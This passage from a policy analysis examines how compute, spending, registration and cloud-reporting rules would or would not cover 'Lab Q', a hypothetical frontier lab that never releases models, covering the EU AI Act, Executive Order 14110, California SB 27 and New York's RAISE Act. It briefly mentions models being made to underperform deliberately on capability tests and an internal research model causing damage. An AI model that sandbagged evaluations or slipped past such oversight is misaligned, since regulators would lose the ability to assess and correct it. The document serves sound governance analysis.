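| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and a better estimate | 130 to 158 |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration | Up to 130 |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips | 116 |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The exact total | 0 |

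They recommend that developers give notice when they commit their chips, because the estimate of computing power is then reliable and developers haven't yet incurred the main expense. They place this point three to four weeks before training in their summary, but later in their table. Both figures are informed guesses because companies don't publish their schedules.

If the EU's two-week deadline for notice applied to Lab Q and the company committed its chips three days before training, its notice could arrive as late as day 11 of training, several days after the model passed 10^25 FLOP. The delay would matter little, since more than a hundred days of training would remain.

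Before training there is no model to test, so early notice is mainly useful for asking about security. A regulator could ask who will have access to the weights, how the company will protect them and which tests it has planned. During training, outside experts could test intermediate versions, and the regulator could compare the company's use of its chips with the plan. Notice at the end of training gives the most accurate figures, but by then there is a model to steal and staff may already be using it. Lab Q has no launch date, so the end of training is the last obvious time to check the model before full internal use.

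### The American order that ignored release

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect this kind of information (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It covered companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts build biological weapons.

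Until the department wrote more detailed conditions, the duty applied to any model above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report

- their ongoing and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

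None of this depended on a release, customers or revenue. Lab Q would have had to report its training run while still planning it. The duty to report test results was weak because the section did not expressly require companies to run the tests. The section also gave the government no power to stop a training run or restrict what a company did with the finished model.

A separate reporting duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Lab Q's 50,000 chips, at 10^15 each, reach 5 × 10^19, which is half the threshold. However, chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the order did not specify which to use. With 8-bit numbers, Lab Q's cluster would be at the threshold. Lab Q also rents its chips, so it would have been more natural for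 the cloud company to report them. The duty to report the model raises neither problem.

On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Every three months, a company would have had to tell the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule counted later fine-tuning as training, and it counted research centres and other non-commercial groups as companies.

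Suppose this rule had been in force and Lab Q had decided in March to start training on 1 September. Its notice would have been due on 15 April, and training would have ended around 26 December, so the government would have had more than eight months to ask about the model before it was complete. If Lab Q had made its plan and started training the day after a deadline, the next deadline would have come about three months later, before the run ended. But with 100,000 chips, it could have finished that run in 58 days, before its notice was due.

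The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, which together would need about 5,000 hours a year to comply. This is a very small burden for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, which is one of the better arguments for a duty to report. However, the burden was small partly because the rule required so little.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the proposed rule lost its legal basis. The order, which had lasted less than fifteen months, shows that a government can write a rule requiring developers to report whether or not they release a product. It is unknown whether the reports made anyone safer, because the department treated what companies told it as confidential.

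Trump's own 2026 order, number 14409, takes a different approach. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes a voluntary framework through which developers can work with the government before they release a model. Lab Q could decline to take part. Because it plans no release, the framework also gives it no set date for contacting the government.

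### Why the same number can mean a different danger

Compute is only an indirect measure of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the main academic defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) reason that more compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring more capabilities, which in turn tend to make the model more dangerous. Each of these relationships is loose. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of thresholds, wrote the same year that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her with approval.

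*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. A developer could get around the first condition by spreading its training over many small clusters. This problem does not currently arise with Lab Q, which rents all its computing power from one company. Most of the recent criticism concerns the second condition.

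**Better algorithms.** Stix and colleagues at Apollo assumed that the compute developers need for the same performance normally falls by two-thirds each year. On that assumption, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. Lab Q's cluster could finish that run in a little over two days, and the run would fall below even the EU's threshold.

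The exact rate is uncertain, because measuring it at the largest scale would mean repeating extremely expensive training runs. Erben and colleagues also point out that the industry has usually used its efficiency gains to build bigger models, which keeps the most advanced ones above the threshold. In 2025 they thought compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but warned that this could reverse. METR's 2026 finding that extra training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration makes the warning more pressing, though it doesn't show that the best models have become small.

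**Reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Then DeepSeek spent roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve its reasoning. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in the final model's parameters. The study says its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

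The formula C = 6ND can greatly undercount training compute because it covers the tokens a model learns from but not the work of producing them. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning alone would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. The hardware method includes both, so this is mostly a measurement problem that a well-written rule can deal with.

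A harder problem is that a small amount of later training can have a large effect. In one experiment the study cites, about 2 percent more compute raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics. Small models seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones, so this is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities in general. But it shows how a lab could improve an existing model in one area while adding little to the total compute used to train it.

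**Synthetic data and distillation.** Developers can train a model on text that another model has written. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The result depends on what the regulator counts. Suppose Lab Q trained a student with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and used its existing model as the teacher:

student's training = 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

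teacher's work = 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The student's training compute alone is below the EU threshold, but adding the teacher's work brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds it. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's work if it guides the student directly during training. They would leave it out if the teacher wrote ordinary text that Lab Q stored and could reuse for other models, although recital 111 of the AI Act says to count synthetic data generation. Neither approach counts the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher.

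A trained model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute to reason for longer or to make many attempts and pick the best. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code, and finds that none covers this. The paper supposes that an ability that would normally need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer used enough compute when running the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, lists using more compute after training as one of four ways around a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model.

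*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI developers were already using about four times as much compute to run models as to train them, and argues that measures of a model's performance should include both. Erben and colleagues argue against counting both in thresholds for developers, because they expect downstream customers to decide how much compute to use when running a model. That reasoning does not apply to Lab Q, where the developer is the only user.

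Once Lab Q finishes training, it can use all its chips to run the model. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, or 10^12. If the chips achieve only 10 percent of their peak speed at this work, they produce

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 / 10^12 = 5 million tokens per second.

A company with 80 staff that can generate 5 million tokens per second could run 100,000 agents at once, at 50 tokens per second each. A threshold based on training compute would treat this the same as a trial of the same model by two engineers.

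**Models that keep learning.** If a developer updates its model every day, training has no clear start or end. Suppose Lab Q began a new model and permanently gave it a tenth of its chips. Its training would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year and pass 10^26 FLOP after about 19 months. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. This would work if the developer has a plan, but it doesn't settle how much a model can change before it needs a new risk assessment.

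### A small lab with an unusual method

Some of these weaknesses matter more than others for a company like Lab Q or Safe Superintelligence. Distillation is probably the least worrying, because it mainly passes on what another model can already do, and a lab that hopes to overtake everyone else needs more than that. Reinforcement learning matters if a regulator relies on C = 6ND alone, but much less if the regulator also looks at the hardware.

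A secret improvement in efficiency is more serious. Regulators can see that a threshold has become too high when a method becomes public or when several companies release cheaper models of the same quality, but they can't adjust it for a discovery they haven't heard of. If Lab Q found a method ten times as efficient as everyone else's, it could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for which others would need 9 × 10^25. Training would take its cluster about five days, and the model would be below every threshold in force. Nobody outside the lab would have test scores or prices to suggest that something had changed.

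Heavy internal use comes next in importance, since a lab with no customers can give its researchers all the chips that other companies reserve for customers. Continuous learning could be just as important, but only if Lab Q's method relies on it.

This worry is limited because a lab with a better method has good reason to apply it at the largest scale it can afford, which would bring its later models above the threshold again. Lab Q's actual model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its investors have paid for 50,000 chips because the company expects to need them. The main danger is that a regulator would miss the first powerful model, and perhaps several more if each already did what the lab wanted.

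### A filter that changes over time

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms but see thresholds as having a limited role. Heim and Koessler want to use them as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look. Tests of a model's capabilities would then determine which safety measures its developer must take. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment but does not by itself determine what anyone has to clean up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly.

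This is a convincing answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If Lab Q's model turned out to be weak, the company would have lost some time on a notice and some tests. But it is a poor answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold never get the closer look.

The obvious alternatives to compute have worse problems with unreleased models. A rule based on user numbers would miss Lab Q, which has no users however capable its model is. Scores on capability tests are closer to what matters, but nobody can measure them before training, and outsiders can't measure them afterwards without access to the model. A developer could also make its model deliberately perform badly on them. Of the usual measures, only compute is available early and doesn't require the regulator to see the model.

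The standard response to falling compute needs is to update the threshold regularly, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats a mechanism for doing so as an essential part of any threshold. But there are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, which argues for lowering it. However, a lower threshold and cheaper chips would bring in many more companies, and some models above the threshold may prove harmless, which argues for raising it. Erben and colleagues illustrated the uncertainty with a forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with figures ranging from 25 to 2,007.

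They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discussed tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, which have been growing four- to fivefold a year. This would suit a regulator with few staff, but it could stop covering Lab Q. A threshold that started at 10^26 and rose fourfold a year would reach 2 × 10^26 after six months and then pass Lab Q's model, even though the model would be no less dangerous. Lab Q would also be among the developers most likely to have a better training method, which could make its model more capable than its compute suggests.

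Rules could instead count all the compute a developer uses for AI research. At 40 percent utilisation, Lab Q's chips perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, and the run that produced its model accounts for less than a third of that. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded experiments from a model's total. This makes sense for comparing models, since an abandoned experiment adds nothing to the final model's parameters. But a lab looking for a new method may use most of its compute on experiments. It could run 60 of them at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, a total of 5.4 × 10^26, without any model reaching 10^25.

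An annual threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all AI research would cover that lab. It would remove the arguments about teacher models, synthetic data and where one model ends and the next begins. If it counted compute used by the agents that do the research, it would also cover much of Lab Q's internal use. The hardware method suits this threshold well because regulators wouldn't need to separate one job from another on the same chips. California's new SB 27 also focuses on research compute, though it would limit the amount.

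A company's total annual compute is an even weaker indicator of how dangerous any particular model is than training compute. A company with hundreds of harmless small models could exceed the threshold, so exceeding it can justify a duty to report and answer questions but hardly a costly set of safety measures. Whether the threshold covers a company also still depends on how much hardware a discovery needs. If Lab Q's method worked with 5,000 chips, the company would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year in total and would stay below the annual threshold too.

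## Could rules attach to the company instead of the model?

An entity-based trigger applies a rule to a company because of what the company is or spends, regardless of what model it has built. A test of yearly research spending could cover Lab Q before it trained anything, even though Lab Q never releases a model, but it would miss a lab that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. Coverage also depends on which figure lawmakers choose. The revenue test in current state laws is also entity-based, but it exempts Lab Q from the main duties because Lab Q has no sales.

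### The Carnegie proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for attaching rules to the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). They think rules that depend on a model's properties go out of date quickly, and their main example is OpenAI's o1. In 2024 many people expected the next frontier model to need far more training compute than the last. Instead OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

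Compute thresholds are also hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Automated AI research creates a worse problem. Suppose Lab Q's model discovers a better design for neural networks, and Lab Q uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rule covers the successor because of the earlier model's contribution, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to design their training around those answers.

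Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute avoids these questions by covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a firm that spent the same amount on a program for predicting share prices would not be covered. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Lawmakers could count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold for models.

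Because the rule counts planned spending, it covers a lab like Lab Q from 1 January if the lab budgets 1.5 billion dollars for the year, whether its training run starts in February or November. The lab also stays covered between training runs, when a regulator may have no new model to ask about.

Once a company meets the test, the rule can cover everything the company does that affects frontier risk, including how it trains, tests, stores and uses its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan are especially interested in dangers that have little to do with any one model. A foreign state might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. A badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal committee meant to restrain them. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent without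 knowledge of biological weapons and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. A rule written for models above a threshold would not cover the weaker one.

Supporters of company-level rules compare frontier developers with banks. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, which works because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so many of its duties apply to the whole institution. An AI developer that retrains its models, gives them new tools and finds new uses for them every week is more like the bank. The comparison fits Lab Q even better than it fits a company with products, because Lab Q never has a finished version to inspect.

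### How a company could stay under a spending test

Lab Q could try to escape the sample definition by splitting itself in two. If one company rented the chips for about 880 million dollars a year and another paid the remaining 620 million, neither would reach a billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick. Corporate law sometimes lets a court disregard the separation between a company and its owner, labour law can treat several linked companies as one employer, and banking rules depend on who controls whom. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. This is a good answer where one owner controls both halves, and a drafter could make it more certain by counting affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 already does for revenue.

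Joint ventures are harder to cover. Suppose two unrelated trading firms each spend 700 million dollars a year on a model they build together, with their own staff and in their own names. Neither firm controls the other, so a test of common control would not combine their spending. The statute would have to count the full cost of a shared project against every partner. That could bring in a partner that contributed very little, so the statute would probably also need to set a minimum share of the cost.

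Spending can also be hard to trace inside a large firm that isn't trying to hide it. A technology company may use the same chips for research, customer service and advertising, and the same engineers may work on all three. Accounting methods matter even for a simple company. If Lab Q bought its 50,000 chips for 30,000 dollars each instead of renting them, it would pay 1.5 billion dollars in the first year and nothing for chips in the second. Spread over five years, the same purchase would count as 300 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for needing intricate definitions, but their own test needs some too. Its advantage is that accountants have long dealt with such questions, and a company with investors already has to produce accounts.

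A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated, though more slowly than Ball and Ramakrishnan fear a compute threshold would. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, a billion dollars rents about 57,000 chips for a year, enough for roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. If the price of computing halved, a company could do twice as much research and stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold because it identifies the leading companies and spares start-ups. That is sensible if danger stays concentrated among the companies that spend the most.

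The objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. Models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and a rule for the largest spenders would not reach their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and so need their own rules. For other developers, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest a separate entity-based rule if there are only a few such companies, and heavy investment in defences, such as stronger critical infrastructure, if there are many.

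But that reply works only if the cheap models are behind the frontier, and a small lab with a much better method could build one that isn't. The case for entity-based triggers therefore depends heavily on frontier research staying expensive. It has so far, and SSI's investors evidently expect that to continue, but a lab that publishes nothing could be the first exception.

A spending test would also overlap with existing model thresholds, since most companies that spend a billion dollars on frontier research will have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The overlap does little harm if a law uses the two tests for different purposes. For example, it could use compute to decide which companies it covers and spending to decide how much each has to do. If a law covers only companies that meet both tests, it is narrower, and a company can avoid it by staying below either threshold. Covering companies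 that meet either test makes the law harder to avoid but brings in more firms with little to hide.

### SB 27, a spending test with limits on research

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, requires both. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring it, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Bonta's office had sued OpenAI in November over the summer's security incidents. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that Bonta sees the bill as a way to address the problems behind that lawsuit.

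The most detailed analysis comes from supporters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, want the bill to slow AI development and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. They are nevertheless frank about its loopholes. By their account, the strictest duties fall on a "very large frontier developer", which is a company that

- spent more than 1 billion dollars on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay
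- has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Lab Q might not qualify. Its chips cost about 880 million dollars, so its 80 employees would have to earn more than 1.5 million each, on average, to bring the total above a billion. Many AI researchers do earn that much if shares count as pay. The rest of Lab Q's budget, such as payments for training data, may not count. Lifland and colleagues also read the test as counting only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. If Lab Q spent a quarter of its computing budget on smaller experiments, about 220 million dollars would not count, and the average pay needed to reach the threshold would rise to more than 4 million.

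The bill also counts only money already spent. A new lab that spent 125 million dollars a month, all of it countable, would not pass a billion until after its eighth month. Lab Q's training run took less than four months, so a company like it could finish its first model and start using it before the duties began. The Carnegie definition would avoid this gap because it also covers planned spending.

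### A cap on research and a wait before internal use

From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of computing power that a very large frontier developer could use for frontier AI research. Training, experiments and running AI agents for research would all count toward the cap. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

A cap on the share of chips used for research would affect companies very differently. If the legislature set the cap at 60 percent, a lab with a million chips that used half of them to serve customers could keep using the other 500,000 for research. Lab Q has no customers and uses nearly all of its 50,000 chips for research. It would have to move 20,000 of them to something else, such as safety work, or leave them idle, even though it does a tenth as much research as the larger lab. The cap would also give Lab Q a reason to launch a product, since chips that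 serve customers do not count as research.

The other main duty is a waiting period. For a set time after a developer last changes the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP, it may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. During that time, it may still train the model further, test it, use it for safety and security, or serve it to customers. The bill doesn't yet set the length of the wait.

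This waiting period is the reverse of a release-triggered rule such as the EU's. Lab Q could sell a new model on the first day but would have to wait before its own researchers used it to build a successor. The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in automated AI research, which customers do not speed up when they use a model to write letters or review contracts. Because customer use is exempt, the waiting period does not prevent customers from misusing a new model and cannot replace checks before release.

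The wait would stop nearly everything Lab Q does with a new model. It could continue its research with an older one, which is how the bill is meant to slow progress without halting it. But the waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, so a model that learned from its work every day would never complete it. A lab that relied on continuous learning would have to freeze a copy and wait.

Lifland and colleagues point out that an exemption for smaller models could undo much of this. Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, and apparently from the research cap too. They think a newly trained model just below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger models that companies could use during a wait of several months. Lab Q could train such a model on its cluster in less than six days and start using it immediately. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing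 or revising the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could buy access to a new model, use it for AI research from the first day, and pass the results back to its developer.

### Reports, penalties and likely opponents

Covered developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' abilities and how they divide their computing power. Becker has told reporters that independent evaluators would check the reports, but Lifland and colleagues say the checks become mandatory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. Until then, a developer could choose the counting method that made its research share look smallest. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety work, if it first made certain findings.

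These penalties would work better against Lab Q than the EU's would. The Attorney General could seek up to 1 million dollars or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. Lab Q has no revenue, so the 1 million dollar limit would apply. A single violation lasting a year could therefore lead to penalties of as much as 365 million dollars, about a quarter of the lab's annual research budget. A court could also order Lab Q to stop.

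Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports the senator's argument that, because of competition, AI development was "just moving too fast" for safety checks. Early coverage mostly quotes people who agree. Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, but expects "some very good objections" to its key provisions. One of the few doubters he cites, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon, worries about limits based on shares of computing power.

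SB 27 is likely to face organised opposition. Several industry groups opposed SB 53, including the Consumer Technology Association, the Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association (Morrison Foerster, 2025). SB 53 mostly required companies to publish information, so these groups have much more to object to in a bill that restricts research. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and hope, "quite optimistically", that it could gain a year or so for safety work, but they fear that it will do too little and start too late. Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill that would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI altogether.

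### Demonstrated capability as a trigger

A law could also apply once a model shows that it can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or carry out AI research with little supervision. This would cover a small lab that used an efficient method to build such a model, but not a company that spent heavily on a harmless one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would reward ignorance. If a bad test result brings inspections and expensive duties, a developer can avoid them by not running the test. This matters less for a public model, because customers, competitors and academics can run the test themselves. Outsiders can't test Lab Q's unreleased model, so Lab Q would decide whether the law applied to it by choosing whether to run the test.

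Timing is also a problem because a dangerous ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure. Researchers disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it may be reasonable to place duties on a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but they advise caution until there is more agreement about the evidence.

Much of the incentive problem goes away if the law requires testing by companies that meet some other condition, such as spending above a threshold, and uses the results to decide what they must do next. Lab Q could no longer avoid the rule by not testing, though it might still test badly on purpose. But this arrangement loses the main advantage of a capability trigger, because a dangerous lab that spends little would never have to test.

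A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, sets thresholds for six measures of a company and adds a requirement about the capability of its systems. Lab Q exceeds at least three of the six thresholds, because it has raised more than $1 billion, spent more than $500 million a year on AI research and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Capital raised is an unusual measure, but it works well for labs that never release a product, since a lab without sales can hardly grow large without investors.

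### Six triggers and four developers

Three more hypothetical developers show how the triggers differ. The large lab earns $20 billion a year from its models and spends $10 billion on research.

The efficient lab has 30 staff, 5,000 rented chips and a method ten times as efficient as everyone else's, so its best model took only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The company spends about $120 million a year, including about $88 million on chips.

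The trading firm earns 5 billion dollars a year. Its AI team used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that only the firm's staff use. The team costs 1.1 billion dollars a year, including 700 million for 40,000 chips. It uses half of the chips for research and the other half to run the model for trading.

| Trigger | Large lab with products | Lab Q | Efficient 30-person lab | AI team in a trading firm |
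|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Yes, for the models it releases | No | No | No |
| Revenue above 500 million dollars | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One model above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research compute above 10^26 FLOP a year | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research spending above 1 billion dollars a year | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what counts as research |
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | Probably, if its products have one | Only if it tests and reports | Only if it tests and reports | Only if it tests and reports |

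A release trigger covers a large lab's products but may miss a stronger model that the lab keeps for its own researchers, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Triggers based on revenue, spending and total research compute cover the whole company, so the law can attach duties to such a model too.

As under SB 53, the trading firm meets the revenue test because of its trades, while Lab Q fails it despite doing more research.

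The spending test gives no clear answer for the trading firm. If running the model for trading is ordinary business, the 350 million dollars of chip rental doesn't count and research spending is 750 million. But if the firm uses each day's trading results to train the next model, a regulator could argue that the trading is also research, which would bring the total to 1.1 billion. The research compute test avoids this dispute because the 20,000 chips that clearly do research perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year, enough to pass the test on their own. Its threshold is also much easier to reach than a billion dollars of spending. Lab Q passes it about six times over, but could fall just outside SB 27, which counts spending more narrowly.

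The efficient lab escapes every test that a regulator could apply from outside. Even its total compute, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, is too low to meet a threshold. A capability trigger would fit it best, but would depend on the lab reporting itself. The lab spends more than the ASSURE Act's threshold of 100 million dollars a year, but its model is below the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold for a frontier developer, so it would probably escape that as well. Lawmakers could cover it by dropping the model condition and keeping the spending one, but they would then also cover every start-up that spends that much on general-purpose AI and has only a mediocre model.

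## How would a regulator find a developer that publishes nothing?

A regulator could easily learn that Lab Q exists, because few companies can raise 6 billion dollars without press coverage. The regulator would find it harder to learn that Lab Q has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and harder still to learn how its staff use that model. No American law requires Lab Q or its suppliers to report the model or its use unless something goes badly wrong. Lab Q's cloud company is in the best position to report the training run, but existing rules for cloud companies cover only foreign customers.

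### The circular problem

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why regulators struggle to tell whether a law covers a developer that releases nothing. A regulator normally works out whether a law covers a company, then demands information and checks whether the company complies. For an AI developer, coverage can depend on its training compute or its models' capabilities. If the developer releases nothing, the regulator has to get these facts from the developer, but it may demand them only from developers it already knows to be covered. When a company sells a model, its customers, competitors and outside researchers supply some of these facts without being asked.

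Under the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could demand information from any covered developer, but it would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could ignore its duty to take part for years, and nobody would notice unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and drug trials, where the regulator sees the plans in advance.

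A regulator may not need to know that a law covers a developer before demanding its records. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the US Supreme Court let a federal official subpoena newspapers' records to find out whether wage law covered them. California's Attorney General can also issue subpoenas in an investigation, so an official who suspected that Lab Q had trained a frontier model could probably make it answer. But the official would need a reason to pick Lab Q. California has no register of frontier developers, and SB 53 doesn't specify how the state should find them.

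### Registration

New York will try the simplest remedy, which is to make developers identify themselves. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the bill Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 added a registration duty to the RAISE Act. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, without a current disclosure statement. The developer files it with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give

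- every name under which the company does business
- the addresses of its head office and its New York offices
- if the company is private, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years
- three people whom the office can contact.

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if these details change or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and divides the cost of administering the act among them.

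None of these details identifies a model. The list does imply that each company has at least started training one, since that is part of the definition of a frontier developer. But a company could complete six training runs as long as Lab Q's before its renewal was due, and none of the new models would change the listed details. The office could probably fix this itself, because the act lets it decide what else the statement must contain. It could ask every developer to list its models and say which ones its staff use.

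The penalty is also weak. The New York State Legislature set it at $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid charges. That is $365,000 a year, which Lab Q spends on research in about two hours. The Attorney General might seek up to $1 million more by arguing that the company had failed to transmit a required document.

Most companies with lawyers and investors would file anyway, because filing is easy and a missing statement is simple to prove once the model becomes known. The trading firm with $5 billion in revenue is a harder case. If it trained its model in Manhattan, it would have to file from the first day of training. Its rivals would then learn from the public list that it was building a frontier model, and it might think secrecy was worth the fine.

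Lab Q doesn't have to file, because it has no revenue and does nothing in New York. A California register with no revenue test would include it from the first day of training if it came forward. Even if it didn't, the regulator would have a reason to ask why if a cloud company named a large customer that was missing from the register.

### Reports from cloud companies

Lab Q's cloud company knows who pays for the 50,000 chips, when the contract starts and how heavily Lab Q uses them. A know-your-customer rule could require the company to check the customer's identity, as banks do when someone opens an account, and to report its largest customers to the government.

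The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule on 29 January 2024. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have needed written programmes for identifying foreign customers and verifying the information. They would also have had to tell the department, within 15 days, about any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and described the training run, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

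A cloud company would have struggled to apply the second part of this rule. It can often tell that a customer is training a large model, because thousands of chips work in step for weeks. But it usually can't see the data or the code, and nobody can test a model's hacking ability before the model exists. A threshold for the number of chips would be much easier to apply.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since. The rule was based on two executive orders. Biden's order 14110 has been revoked, but the revocation recorded in the Federal Register did not include the other order, from January 2021. The department might therefore still be able to complete the part about identifying customers.

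### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

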